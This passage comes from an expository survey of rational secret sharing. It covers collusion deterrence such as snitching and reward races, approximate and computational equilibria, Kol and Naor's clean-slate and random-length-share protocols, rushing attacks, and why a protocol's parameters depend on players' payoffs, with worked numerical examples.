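A coalition therefore gains no more by deviating during the computation than by deviating with a mediator. The other players notice and stop, the deviation has no effect, or some players end up with wrong values, as if a coalition member had lied in the exchange. Coalition members thus have a reason to follow the computation's instructions, although they may still try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Against such players, multiparty computation needs cryptography only if k ≥ n/2, in which case the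 protocol is only approximately an equilibrium.

The dealer's signatures also need cryptography, but the dealer can replace them with the same kind of verification data the players use to check each other's values. The bounds on α and β must then allow for the small chance that a false share passes the check. When m ≤ n − 2k, the players need neither signatures nor verification data for the shares, because they can correct false shares.

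Like Gordon and Katz's protocol, this one can reconstruct the result of a joint computation. Because the players choose the threshold for the shares of the result, they can tolerate coalitions of any size k < n/3 by correcting false values, any k < n/2 by detecting them, and any k < n with cryptography and the threat to stop.

### Coalitions that can rebuild the secret in private

All of these results require k < m. A coalition of m players can pool its original shares to learn the secret before the protocol starts. It can also compute h(0) from its own values in each stage, so it knows which stages are tests and no choice of α deters it. If there are fewer than m other players, the coalition can keep the secret from them by staying silent.

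If three players conspired in a 3-out-of-7 scheme with signed shares, the other four could still recover the secret without them. The conspirators would gain nothing if payoffs depended only on who knows the secret at the end. But they would have known it from the start, which matters if it was supposed to stay hidden until a certain time, as with sealed bids or an embargoed document.

No reconstruction protocol can stop players from recovering the secret early, so recent schemes try to make this detectable or costly. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes its goal as the dual of rational secret sharing, which gives players a reason to reconstruct the secret.

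An older approach, traceable secret sharing, identifies players who sell their shares. If f players, fewer than m, sell a program that outputs the secret when a buyer adds m − f more shares, a tracer can identify them by running the program on chosen inputs. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) note that earlier traceable schemes rely on a designated tracer with private keys. Tracing also requires a program to examine. If m conspirators instead enter their shares into a multiparty computation that outputs only the secret, they produce no such program and don't see one another's shares.

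Dziembowski and colleagues address this by making reconstruction require an enormous number of hash computations. A hash function turns its input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. One machine can compute hashes very quickly, but computing them through multiparty computation is far slower. Conspirators who don't trust each other therefore cannot do all the work jointly, so one of them has to do it alone.

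In the n-out-of-n version, each player i chooses a random string Xᵢ, and the dealer chooses a much shorter random string Y. Let X be the exclusive or of all the Xᵢ. The dealer and players jointly compute Z, the hash of X followed by Y, without anyone seeing X. They send Z to a judge, which can be a program on a blockchain that holds a deposit from each player. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key derived from Y. To reconstruct it, the players pool their strings to get X, and one of them tries possible values of Y until the hash equals Z.

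Any player who carries out this search must know X, which is evidence that the players pooled their strings. That player can betray the others by giving X to the dealer, who shows the judge that X and Y together produce Z. The judge can then take a conspirator's deposit. A dishonest dealer cannot frame an honest player, even with everyone else's help, because X depends on the honest player's random string.

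The full scheme repeats this construction many times, so that conspirators cannot avoid leaving evidence by getting lucky in a joint search. If they can jointly compute about a billion hashes (2³⁰) before the secret becomes public, and the scheme uses 128 repetitions, each Y is 27 bits long. Sharing the secret then takes 128 joint hashes, and legitimately reconstructing it takes about 8.6 billion hashes on one machine. For other thresholds, the scheme combines Shamir's shares with a two-player version for each pair of players, and the number of joint hashes grows with n².

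Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to cover conspirators who can also use a trusted third party, such as a program on a blockchain. In their version, honest players no longer have to compute hashes jointly.

Snitching relies on distrust among the conspirators. If one attacker controls m or more shares, nobody is left to betray the attacker, so the scheme does not help against the large-scale hijacking that partly motivates the 2006 definition of k-resilience. The evidence also becomes useless once the secret is legitimately public. Dziembowski and colleagues leave open what reward would persuade a conspirator to come forward.

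Gong, Kate and colleagues point out in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* that conspirators may collude through channels nobody has anticipated, such as a cloud service that computes on encrypted data. Their scheme therefore makes no assumption about how players collude. The first player to prove knowledge of the secret before the permitted time receives a reward, and everyone else pays a fine. Once a group has the secret, all its rational members race to report it. At least one of them has no better than an even chance of winning and, if the fine is large enough, does better by refusing to collude.

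Suppose the secret is worth 6 to a conspirator, the reward is 3, and each player who isn't fined earns a fee of 1. A conspirator with an even chance of winning the race expects 6 + ½(3 + 1) − ½·fine, compared with 1 for staying honest. The fine therefore has to exceed 14.

This rule can punish innocent players. In a 3-out-of-7 scheme, two malicious players who don't care about fines could collude with one rational player, who reports the secret and collects the reward. The four players who did nothing would still be fined. Gong and colleagues show that avoiding such errors entirely requires giving up ordinary m-out-of-n sharing, because any m players can reconstruct the secret and the reports don't show which players did.

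A dealer can deter collusion by restricting which groups can reconstruct the secret. With seven players, the dealer can allow only the groups 123, 145, 167, 256, 346, 357 and 247, along with larger groups that contain one of them. Any two players belong to exactly one of these seven groups, so if only players 1 and 4 report collusion, their accomplice must have been player 5, who pays the fine. Further rules deal with reports from several groups at once. However, the absence of three players, such as 1, 2 and 3, can block a legitimate reconstruction, whereas in ordinary 3-out-of-7 sharing it would take five. The restricted scheme also stops deterring collusion if even one player is malicious, although it still never makes honest players worse off.

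Conspirators can also defend themselves by agreeing to punish informers. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) consider groups that can enforce such agreements, for example by taking a deposit from each member that they lose if they report the others. They prove that no scheme can deter these groups unconditionally, even if reports are anonymous and identify every conspirator. A race to report works by making the conspiracy unstable, and enforceable agreements make it stable again. A scheme can still make the agreement expensive. Theirs needs only a small deposit from each player and withstands conspirators whose own deposits are roughly m times as large.

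The penalty needed to deter a sale also depends on how long the stolen secret remains useful. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a key protects information worth $50,000 in each period, discounted by 5% per period. If the key never changes, a group that sells it once gives the buyer access to every later period, so the penalty has to be $1,000,000. If the committee replaces the key every four periods, the penalty falls to about $185,500, and if it replaces the key every period, to $50,000. A fine of $500,000 that investigators impose 40% of the time has an expected cost of $200,000, which would deter the sale of a key that lasts four periods but not one that never changes.

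## When the equilibrium rests on cryptography

Protocols that rely on cryptography are only approximate equilibria, because a player can try to guess a key without risking a lower payoff. Suppose two players run Gordon and Katz's protocol without a dealer, and the messages of their joint computation contain player 2's share encrypted with a 128-bit key. Player 1 tries a random key. If it is right, player 1 computes the secret, stops and gets 3; otherwise, player 1 carries on with the protocol and still gets 1. The guess raises player 1's expected payoff by 2 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, so following the protocol is not exactly a best response.

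### Ignoring tiny gains

Abraham and colleagues therefore weaken their definition when they use cryptography. A joint strategy σ is ε-k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every member i of C and every joint alternative τ_C,

Uᵢ(σ_−C, σ_C) ≥ Uᵢ(σ_−C, τ_C) − ε.

In an ε-k-resilient equilibrium, no member of a coalition of at most k players can gain more than ε by deviating. If ε is tiny, players may not find it worth the trouble to look for such a deviation. For k = 1, this is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues' cryptographic protocol achieves ε-k-resilience for every k < m and every ε > 0.

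Besides ignoring small gains, the theorem assumes that players' computing power is limited, because a player with unlimited computing power could try all the keys and gain 2. Kol and Naor's *Cryptography and Game Theory* (2008) uses a definition that includes both conditions. In a computational equilibrium, no efficient deviation gains a non-negligible amount. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter κ, which we can think of as the key length in bits. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of κ. A gain is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/κᶜ once κ is large enough. For example, a player who tests κ³ keys gains 2κ³/2^κ on average, which is negligible. At κ = 128, that is about two million keys and an average gain of about 10⁻³².

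The definition extends to coalitions in the same way as k-resilience: no member may gain a non-negligible amount from any efficient joint deviation.

### How a breakable key can unravel a protocol

Kol and Naor think that these definitions hide a flaw. Players see each other's messages but not each other's programs, so a player can send exactly the messages that the protocol prescribes and do extra work on the side. In a protocol without a dealer, this leads to trouble in four steps:

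1. In the first iteration, the players enter their shares into a joint computation. Their messages contain the shares in encrypted form, and everyone keeps a copy.
2. In each iteration, every player also tests one key on that copy, and stores the right key when it turns up. This takes little effort and nobody else notices.
3. If there are K possible keys, everyone has the right one by iteration K. A player who gets that far can compute the secret, and does better to quit than to help the others learn it.
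4. Iteration K − 1 is now the last one in which cooperation could matter, so players withhold there too. Backward induction carries the same reasoning back to the first iteration.

Using longer keys in later iterations doesn't help, because the players can keep attacking their copy of the first iteration. The protocol effectively has a last round even though its rules don't set one, and the players all know when it comes.

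The players will almost certainly never reach that round. With β = 0.3 and a 128-bit key, the chance that the protocol is still running at iteration K is 0.7 to the power of 2¹²⁸, which has more than 10³⁷ zeros after the decimal point. Even with a 20-bit key, which is trivial to break, the chance has more than 160,000 zeros after the decimal point.

Kol and Naor accept that the event is rare, but backward induction doesn't weight its steps by their probability. At each step, players ask what they would do if they got that far. A failure in a round that is almost never reached can therefore spread back to the first round.

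Gordon and Katz's protocol with a fixed limit unravels in the same way and shows the same gap between the two ways of reasoning. If two players agree to stop after 100 iterations and one follows the protocol, the other's best deviation is to withhold their share in the last iteration, which gains less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ on average. The shortened protocol is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε above that bound.

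The importance of the induction depends on what players believe about each other's reasoning. In the first iteration, withholding is worth 0.9 against a partner who sends. If the partner would also send in the second iteration, sending now and withholding next time is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. So it makes sense to withhold at once only if the player seriously doubts that the partner will send a second time. The induction is a reason for that doubt only if the player thinks the partner has reasoned back through all 2¹²⁸ steps, which is hard to believe of any real player. The objection is therefore a strong one to the claim that these protocols are stable among perfect reasoners, but it is only a weak reason not to use them.

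### Staying stable after any number of iterations

Kol and Naor propose a stricter test in their paper on games for exchanging information. They call a protocol an everlasting equilibrium if following it remains a best response at every point that play can reach while everyone follows it. Exact Nash equilibria pass, because a player who could gain by deviating at such a point could plan the deviation from the start. Approximate equilibria may fail, because a large gain at an unlikely point can raise a player's expected payoff by less than ε.

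Everlasting equilibrium is a weaker condition than subgame perfection, which also covers points in the game that players reach only after someone deviates. It excludes promises that players would not keep, such as a promise to cooperate in the last round, but not threats that they would not carry out.

The version for cryptographic protocols is called computational C-immunity, where C is a list of permissible coalitions. It is unrelated to t-immunity. After any number of iterations, following the protocol must still be a computational equilibrium for every coalition on the list, whatever else the players have computed in the meantime. Kol and Naor require this only at the start of each iteration, because players who break a key partway through an iteration may well want to deviate.

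C-immunity alone does not show that a protocol is good. The single-round 3-out-of-5 protocol is C-immune for coalitions of up to two because it has no later iterations, yet staying silent weakly dominates sending a share.

Assuming that payoffs shrink over time would also avoid the induction. Kol and Naor reject this assumption because payoffs in late rounds would no longer reflect what the players want.

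### Encryption that sometimes hides nothing

Their cryptographic solution ensures that the messages from a test contain no information about the secret, so players can learn nothing about it from their copies, however long they work on them.

The main tool is meaningful/meaningless encryption. With probability β, the key generator produces a meaningful public key, which works normally. Otherwise it produces a meaningless one, and messages encrypted with it can't be recovered even with unlimited computing power. Only players with the private key can easily tell the two kinds apart.

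One construction modifies an encryption scheme by Goldwasser and Micali. The private key is a pair of large primes, and the public key is their product N together with a number x. To encrypt a bit b, the sender picks a random y that has no factor in common with N and computes y²·xᵇ modulo N. The key is meaningless if x is itself a square modulo N. A toy example with the primes 3 and 7 shows why:

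| Public key (N = 21) | Possible encryptions of 0 | Possible encryptions of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5, meaningful | 1, 4, 16 | 5, 17, 20 |
| x = 4, meaningless | 1, 4, 16 | 1, 4, 16 |

The squares modulo 21, excluding multiples of 3 and 7, are 1, 4 and 16. With x = 5, anyone who knows the primes can check whether a ciphertext is a square and so read the bit. With x = 4, both bits produce the same three ciphertexts with the same probabilities, so knowing the primes doesn't help. Someone who doesn't know the primes also has to decide whether x is a square, which seems infeasible when the primes are large.

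Kol and Naor's protocol, which they call clean-slate, repeats four steps:

1. The players jointly generate a key pair from a random seed. They publish the public key, and each player receives one piece of the seed. They also publish a commitment to each piece, so that nobody can later pass off a false one.
2. Each player encrypts their share of the secret with the public key, along with data that proves the share is genuine, and broadcasts the result.
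3. In a second joint computation, the players enter their pieces of the seed to rebuild the private key. If the key is meaningful, the computation decrypts the shares and checks them. It tells the players only whether the check succeeded.
4. All players broadcast their pieces of the seed simultaneously. Everyone can now rebuild the private key. If it is meaningful, they decrypt the shares and recover the secret. If not, they start again with a new key.

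If anyone deviates, the others stop for good.

In the earlier protocols, players entered their original shares into a joint computation in every iteration. Here the shares appear only in the ciphertexts of step 2. Even if a player has broken the keys from a thousand tests, the ciphertexts could equally well encode any shares, so the player begins the next iteration knowing no more about the shares than before the first.

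A coalition that withholds a piece of the seed in step 4 takes the same gamble as in the earlier protocols, so the same bound on β deters it. Kol and Naor prove that the protocol is computationally C-immune for all coalitions of fewer than m players if β and the chance of guessing the secret are small enough.

Players can still expect a small gain from trying to guess the current key, so this remains an approximate equilibrium, but here the opportunity doesn't grow as the protocol goes on. The proof has to assume that the cryptography resists attackers who start with any useful stored information, since players might have accumulated some by a very late iteration. Each iteration also takes two joint computations.

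The protocol extends to computing functions of private inputs. In each iteration, the players jointly prepare a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of the function that reveals only the result. They then encrypt the circuit's coded inputs instead of shares.

### Why fixed-size shares are not enough

Kol and Naor's other solution uses no cryptography. It has to get around an impossibility theorem from their earlier paper. The theorem applies to players who have preferences like those in the running example, can communicate only by broadcast, have unlimited computing power and get no further help from the dealer.

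The theorem depends on the idea of a revelation point, a point in the public record of messages at which someone may not yet know the secret, but after which everyone will, whatever the protocol has the players broadcast next. Everyone can recognise such a point. In the 3-out-of-5 scheme where all five players broadcast at once, the start of the game is a revelation point.

If the shares come from a finite set, every Nash equilibrium in which players quit as soon as they know the secret has a revelation point. A player who stays silent there still learns the secret from the others' messages, so deviating doesn't lower that player's payoff and the equilibrium cannot be strict. If every player stays silent, however, nobody learns the secret. For two players, Kol and Naor proved the stronger result given earlier, that no Nash equilibrium exists at all.

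The proof eliminates possible deals of shares one after another. It starts with one deal and a round in which the players would learn the secret under that deal. They must all learn it in that round whatever random choices they make, because otherwise some combination of choices would let one player learn it first and leave. So if the game continues past that round, everyone can rule out the deal. The same argument then applies to another deal that is still possible. Each repetition removes at least one deal, so if there are finitely many, the process must end, and it can end only at a revelation point.

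The theorem does not apply to protocols with tests because they fall outside its model. Halpern and Teague's protocol uses private messages to hide which iteration is real. Gordon and Katz's original version relies on the dealer to hide it, and the versions without a dealer use cryptography.

### Shares of random length

With infinitely many possible deals, the elimination does not have to end. Kol and Naor use this in a scheme where the length of a share is random and has no upper limit.

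For 2-out-of-2 sharing, the dealer makes a list of random possible secrets and puts the real one at a random position. One player gets the whole list. The other gets only the part before the real secret. Neither knows whose list is longer. Here the secret is 7, in position 5:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Short list | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | | | |

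In each iteration, each player broadcasts the next number on their list, or stays silent if the list has ended. The first number that only one player broadcasts is the secret.

The player with the long list can't tell when the other will stop broadcasting. But the player with the short list knows after iteration 4 that the next number is real, and might broadcast a guess to hide that their list has ended. The dealer therefore divides each iteration into a random number of stages, and players broadcast only in the last stage. Each share gives the number of stages for the iterations on its list. The player with the short list knows that iteration 5 is decisive but doesn't know which of its stages is the last. The other player knows how many stages iteration 5 has, but can't tell that it is the decisive one.

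The dealer also keeps each number masked until the iteration before the players need it, so they can't guess the secret from numbers further down the list. Players can detect false messages using verification data like that in Abraham and colleagues' protocol. In larger groups, one player gets the short list and everyone else gets the long one.

The dealer stops after each step with probability β, so both the position of the secret and the number of stages follow a geometric distribution. Kol and Naor prove that for small enough β the scheme is a strict everlasting equilibrium, if we again consider only strategies in which players quit on learning the secret. The scheme doesn't require players to care who else learns the secret.

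This stability requires a much longer protocol. For the running example with two players and ten equally likely secrets, the condition in Kol and Naor's proof requires β to be below about 1/177. The players then need about 177 iterations of 177 stages each, or more than 31,000 stages on average, compared with about four iterations of Gordon and Katz's protocol. A larger β might also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

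The scheme also protects only against single deviators, not coalitions. In a group of three or more, the player with the short list and any other player can compare lists to find where the secret is, and so learn it before the decisive iteration. The clean-slate protocol handles coalitions but needs cryptography, which this scheme avoids. Because the scheme needs a dealer who knows the secret and can prepare the lists, it doesn't extend to joint computations on private inputs.

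If the length of the lists is limited, the protocol is no longer everlasting and backward induction applies again, even if the limit is rarely reached. If β = 0.01, for instance, the secret lies beyond position 1,375 less than once in a million times. Kol and Naor note that, for a version of their scheme that is already only an ε-equilibrium, such a limit at most doubles ε if the chance of reaching it is below ε.

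### Ignoring what players will never observe

Psomas and colleagues want a definition of equilibrium that disregards extremely unlikely histories, whereas Kol and Naor want a protocol to remain stable even after such a history occurs.

In their pseudo-Nash equilibrium, players compare average payoffs over a sample of runs. Let X be a player's payoff from following the protocol and Y the payoff from some deviation, and let X̄ and Ȳ be the averages over s independent runs of each. The deviation doesn't count as an improvement if

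Pr[Ȳ ≥ X̄] − Pr[X̄ ≥ Ȳ] ≤ δ

for a small δ. In the full definition, for every c ≥ 1 there must be some larger exponent d such that, with κᵈ runs, the difference is below 1/κᶜ for all large enough κ. A protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if no deviation by a single player counts as an improvement.

The number of runs is polynomial in κ, so events with negligible probability almost never appear in the sample. With a 128-bit key, a player who makes one guess per run has about a 5 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of succeeding at least once in 128² runs. In an ordinary game with bounded payoffs that don't depend on κ, the average payoffs converge to the expected payoffs as the sample grows. Psomas and colleagues prove that pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibria are the same in such games.

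Their main theorem lets a game theorist analyse a game as if its cryptography were unbreakable. If a joint strategy is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with ideal cryptography, it remains one when a secure real protocol replaces the ideal version. This holds because every deviation in the real game has a counterpart in the ideal game, and no efficient test can distinguish the payoffs of the two. The theorem allows assumptions that certain computational problems are hard, but not assumptions about behaviour, such as that most players are honest, because the equilibrium is supposed to predict behaviour.

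Unlike the earlier definitions, this one ignores the size of a rare payoff as well as its probability. Suppose X is 0 or 2 with equal probability, while Y is 2^(2κ) with probability 2^(−κ) and otherwise 0. The expected value of X is 1 and that of Y is 2^κ, but a player who compares samples will almost always prefer X. The definition therefore departs from the assumption that players maximise expected payoffs. This seems reasonable when breaking a key raises a player's payoff from 1 to 3, but less so when the rare payoff is worth more than everything else in the game.

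Psomas and colleagues apply the definition to Halpern and Teague's 3-out-of-3 protocol with α = 1/3, so each iteration succeeds with probability 1/27. A player gets 2^κ if everyone learns the secret, 2^(κ+1) + 2 if only that player learns it, and 1 if nobody does. The players give up after κ + 1 iterations. Halpern and Teague's theorem rules out any such limit, yet the shortened protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, because players reach the limit with negligible probability.

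The shortened protocol is not an ε-Nash or computational Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues' proof of this compares it with a protocol in which all three players ignore the limit, which is not a deviation by one player. The conclusion is still correct, because a player who withholds in the last iteration gains about (52/27)^κ/27 on average, which grows without bound as κ increases.

"Negligible" describes how the probability of failure behaves as κ grows, and here κ has to be large. At κ = 128, the players still fail to finish about 0.8% of the time, so a sample of κ⁴ runs, the smallest the proof uses, would include about two million failures. The expected number of failures in κ⁴ runs falls below one only when κ reaches about 700. A designer who wants a limit that players will practically never reach should therefore calculate the probability directly.

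The definition also considers only deviations by one player, not by coalitions, and the main theorem assumes cryptography that is secure against one corrupted player. The natural extension would compare each member's average payoff for every coalition of up to k players, and use protocols that are secure against k corrupted players. Psomas and colleagues mention that both fields have ways to model coordinated deviations, but they prove their results only for individuals. For coalitions, the available guarantees are ε-k-resilience and computational C-immunity.

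## Message timing and knowledge of preferences

Most of the protocols described so far assume that all players send their messages before seeing anyone else's, and that the designer knows how much each player would gain from being the only one to learn the secret. Both assumptions may be false in a real system.

### How rushing defeats a hidden round

Gordon and Katz's protocol deters cheating because players have to decide whether to send a share before they know whether the iteration is real. Rushing lets a player see the other's share before deciding. In the earlier two-player example, player 1 holds the share 4, and player 2's share is 1 in a real iteration and 9 in a test. If player 2's message arrives first and is a 1, player 1 computes the secret, 7, and stops without sending the 4. If it is a 9, player 1 recognises the test, sends the 4 and waits for the next iteration. Player 1 never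 withholds a share in a test, so player 2 never has a reason to stop.

Player 1 is then certain to get 3 and player 2 to get −1, whatever the value of β. Player 2 can foresee this and does better to stay silent. Having both players commit to their shares before revealing them doesn't help, because the last player to reveal a share has the same choice.

### Recognising the real iteration only afterwards

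Fuchsbauer and colleagues solve this by letting players find out that an iteration was real only in the next one, when everyone already has the secret. The protocol runs over ordinary point-to-point channels, where players send each other separate messages one after another. The dealer takes no part after handing out the shares, and the players don't need multiparty computation.

The main tool is a verifiable random function. Only the owner of a secret key can compute its values, which look random to everyone else. The owner can also prove that a value is the only correct one for a given input. In the 2-out-of-2 version, each player i owns two such functions, Fᵢ for masking the secret and Gᵢ for signalling:

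1. The dealer draws the number r of the real iteration from a geometric distribution, so that each iteration is real with probability β if no earlier one was.
2. The dealer gives player 1 the secret masked with F₂(r), along with the signal G₂(r + 1). Player 2 gets the secret masked with F₁(r), along with G₁(r + 1).
3. In iteration i, player 2 sends F₂(i) and G₂(i) with proofs. If G₂(i) matches the stored signal, player 1 knows that the previous iteration was real, outputs the value found there, sends one last message and stops. Otherwise, player 1 uses F₂(i) to unmask a new candidate for the secret.
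4. Player 1 sends F₁(i) and G₁(i) with proofs, and player 2 does the same checks.

If a message is missing or its proof is wrong, the recipient stops and outputs the candidate from the previous iteration.

The table shows a run with secret 7 and r = 3. The original protocol masks values with XOR, but here we add the mask modulo 11. Since F₂(3) = 5 and F₁(3) = 10, the dealer gives player 1 the number 7 + 5 = 12 ≡ 1 (mod 11) and player 2 the number 7 + 10 = 17 ≡ 6 (mod 11).

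| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 sends | 4 | 9 | 5 | Signal |
| Player 1's candidate | 8 | 3 | 7 | |
| Player 1 sends | 6 | 0 | 10 | Signal |
| Player 2's candidate | 0 | 6 | 7 | |

Player 1 can stop after seeing the signal in iteration 4, but player 2 already has the candidate 7 and will output it. To learn the secret alone, player 1 would have to stop in iteration 3, when nothing distinguishes the 7 from the earlier 8 and 3. Stopping early is therefore the same gamble as withholding a share in Gordon and Katz's protocol, and the same bound on β applies once we allow for guessing. With eleven possible secrets, β must be below about 0.27. The players then need about four iterations on average, plus one for the signal.

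Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that their protocol is a computational version of a strict equilibrium. The definition counts only deviations that the other player could detect before the deviator produces an output, which excludes harmless ones such as doing a pointless calculation or sending nonsense after finishing. Any efficient deviation that counts must reduce the deviator's expected utility by a non-negligible amount. The protocol satisfies this because there is only one valid message at each point, and players treat anything else as a refusal to continue. Having only one valid message also stops players from hiding extra information in their messages, for example to collude.

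The definition of stability with respect to trembles makes a similar allowance. If there is a small chance that player 2 will give away the secret, player 1 may gain by watching for it, but has no reason to outwardly deviate from the protocol.

Kol and Naor's objection to breakable keys still applies. A player who eventually breaks the other player's functions can work out which iteration is real and unmask the secret, so backward induction can start from that point.

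### Larger groups and delayed messages

For m-out-of-n sharing, the dealer hides the secret in a polynomial of degree at most m − 1, as in Shamir's scheme, and masks each player's point with that player's function. A second polynomial, whose value at 0 is 0, provides the signal in the same way. Every player receives all the masked points. In each iteration, the participants send the values that unmask their own points and then interpolate both polynomials.

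If exactly m players take part, a coalition of m − 1 can unmask all its own points but still needs the remaining player's point. When that player's message arrives, the coalition can compute a candidate for the secret but can't tell whether it is right. The protocol therefore withstands coalitions of up to m − 1 players, with the same bound on β.

An extra participant can help a conspirator cheat. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 run the protocol in a 3-out-of-5 scheme while player 4 watches. If players 3 and 4 conspire, they can unmask four points as soon as players 1 and 2 have sent their values. In the real iteration, all four points lie on one polynomial of degree at most 2, whereas in a test they do so only by chance. The conspirators can therefore recognise the real iteration immediately and stop before player 3 sends anything.

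The dealer can prevent this by preparing a separate copy of the protocol for each possible number of participants. The players then use the copy that requires every participant's value. This still assumes that all conspirators take part openly. If some may instead help from outside, the dealer needs a copy for every possible group of m players, which is ten copies for 3-out-of-5 sharing and 184,756 for 10-out-of-20.

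The protocol can also run on an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long and arrive out of order, but eventually arrive. Players can't tell a late message from one that was never sent, so they can't punish silence by stopping. Each player waits for m − 1 valid messages before moving on to the next iteration, and stops only after receiving an invalid one. When exactly m players take part, this means waiting for everyone else. Players can send the signal only after finishing the real iteration, so those who send it already have the right candidate. Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove this result in an extension of the usual model, answering a question that Halpern and Teague left open.

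All these versions assume that players can't recognise the secret. If player 1 can test the candidate 7 in iteration 3, rushing works again. This is a serious restriction, because people can often test a password by trying to log in, or a signing key by checking it against its public key. With simultaneous broadcast, recognising the secret doesn't help, because each player has already sent the message that gives it to the others. Fuchsbauer and colleagues report that this weakness is unavoidable without simultaneous channels.

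### Kol and Naor's alternatives

Kol and Naor prove that no two-player protocol in which only one player broadcasts at a time can be an exact Nash equilibrium, even if the shares have unlimited length. Their scheme with long and short lists therefore achieves only an approximate equilibrium when they adapt it to this setting.

If the player with the short list spoke first in the decisive iteration, the others would learn from that player's silence that the next number on their own lists was the secret. They could then leave without broadcasting it. The dealer therefore chooses a random speaking order for each iteration and gives the short list to whoever speaks last in the decisive one. By the time this player falls silent, the others have broadcast what the player needs. Players can then gain only by broadcasting a forged number, and the dealer can add verification data to make a forgery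 exponentially unlikely to succeed.

The expected number of rounds is proportional to n/β, so it increases with the size of the group. In the protocol by Fuchsbauer and colleagues, it grows only with 1/β. As in the simultaneous version, two players who compare their lists can find out where the secret is.

Kol and Naor also adapt their cryptographic clean-slate protocol, which does withstand coalitions. In each iteration, the players jointly generate one key pair for every possible secret. At most one of these keys is meaningful. If there is one, a joint computation moves it to the position that corresponds to the secret, such as position 7 if the secret is 7. The players then go through the positions one at a time, revealing the pieces needed to rebuild each key.

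The last player to reveal a piece for position 7 can see that this key is the meaningful one, and so knows that the secret is 7. But if that player stops there, the others also conclude that the secret is 7.

The number of rounds this method takes is proportional to Nn/β, where N is the number of possible secrets. With five players and β = 0.25, it takes on the order of 220 rounds for eleven possible secrets and 200,000 for a four-digit PIN, and it is impractical for a 128-bit key. Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol has no such limit, but it is still vulnerable to backward induction, which the clean-slate design avoids.

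### What a few honest players change

Ong, Parkes and colleagues, in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (2009), give a protocol that needs only two rounds on a standard broadcast channel. They assume that a few players follow the protocol even when it isn't in their interest, perhaps out of altruism or because changing the software is too much trouble. Nobody needs to know who these players are.

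1. Players 1 to m − 1 broadcast their shares.
2. If all of these shares are valid, the remaining n − m + 1 players broadcast theirs. Otherwise, they stay silent.

A rational player in the second group already has m shares after the first round and has no reason to send their own. But the players in the first group need only one more share, and a single honest player in the second group will provide it. If someone in the first group withholds a share, the honest players stay silent too, and nobody learns the secret.

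Let q be the probability that the second group contains no honest player. In the running example, ignoring guesses, a player in the first group who sends a share gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q. Withholding is worth 0, so sending is better if q is below 1/2. If each player is honest with probability h, independently of the others, then q = (1 − h)^(n−m+1). With 50-out-of-100 sharing and h = 0.1, q is about 0.5%, so a small proportion of honest players is enough. In a 3-out-of-5 scheme with the same h, q is 73%, so the protocol fails.

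This protocol has a known last round, which would make it fail if all the players were purely rational. Backward induction starts from the claim that nobody will send a useful share in the last round, and that claim is false when some players are honest. The players in the first group then have a reason to earn the honest players' cooperation.

Ong and colleagues prove that the protocol is an exact trembling-hand equilibrium, as long as players value learning the secret enough compared with keeping it from others. They don't specify what rational players in the second group do after a successful first round, because it doesn't affect anyone's incentive to follow the rest of the protocol. Rushing doesn't help, because the incentives in each round are the same whatever order the messages arrive in. The drawback is that, with probability about q, the first group never learns the secret. Ong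 and colleagues prefer this to an approximate equilibrium, in which players who look for small gains may start to deviate and create opportunities for larger ones.

Their main result covers only individual deviations, and a coalition of two can defeat the protocol. Suppose players 1 and 4 conspire in a 3-out-of-5 scheme. Player 1 refuses to broadcast but privately gives its own share to player 4. Player 2 broadcasts as usual, so the pair has three shares. Everyone in the second group who follows the protocol stays silent, so only the conspirators learn the secret.

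Moses and Rangan (2011), in *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security*, try to protect against coalitions by assuming k + 1 honest players and repeating a two-stage exchange. The players first reconstruct a masked candidate for the secret, then the mask and an indicator of whether the candidate is real. Moses and Rangan state that the scheme gives exact resilience to coalitions of up to k players and approximate resilience to coalitions of up to m − 1. However, any k players can rebuild the masks and indicators from their own shares, so they could find the real exchange in advance and withhold their shares in its first stage. The scheme as described therefore doesn't seem to achieve these bounds.

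### Why the designer needs to know the payoffs

In the protocols with hidden rounds, β must be smaller the more players value learning the secret alone. No single β works for every payoff, so the designer has to know how much they value it. Asking them is unreliable, because a player who hopes to cheat has a reason to understate this value so that the designer chooses a larger β. In *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, Asharov and Lindell add that players may not know their own payoffs, and ask whether one protocol can work for all payoffs.

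They prove that no two-player protocol can be payoff-independent. Such a protocol would have to be a computational equilibrium for every payoff from learning the secret alone that grows at most polynomially in the security parameter. If a cheater could learn the secret alone with probability 1% and otherwise got nothing, a player who valued that outcome more than 100 times as much as both players learning the secret would prefer to cheat. The same reasoning applies to any non-negligible chance of success, so the protocol would have to be fair even against a malicious player who cared only about breaking it.

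Cleve proved in 1986 that two players who don't trust each other can't toss a fair coin by exchanging messages in turn. Such a protocol without simultaneous messages would contradict this theorem, because two players could use it to toss a fair coin by jointly generating shares of a random bit and then reconstructing the bit.

With simultaneous broadcast, fair coin tossing is easy, because each player can broadcast a random bit and take the exclusive or of the two bits. Asharov and Lindell therefore give a separate proof that the number of rounds must increase with the temptation to cheat. For example, suppose the secret is revealed in one of 100 rounds. A player who withholds in a random round has a 1% chance of picking the right one. If learning the secret alone is worth 1,000, this gamble is worth 10, compared with 1 for following the protocol. More rounds would reduce the chance of success,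 but a larger payoff would make the gamble attractive again.

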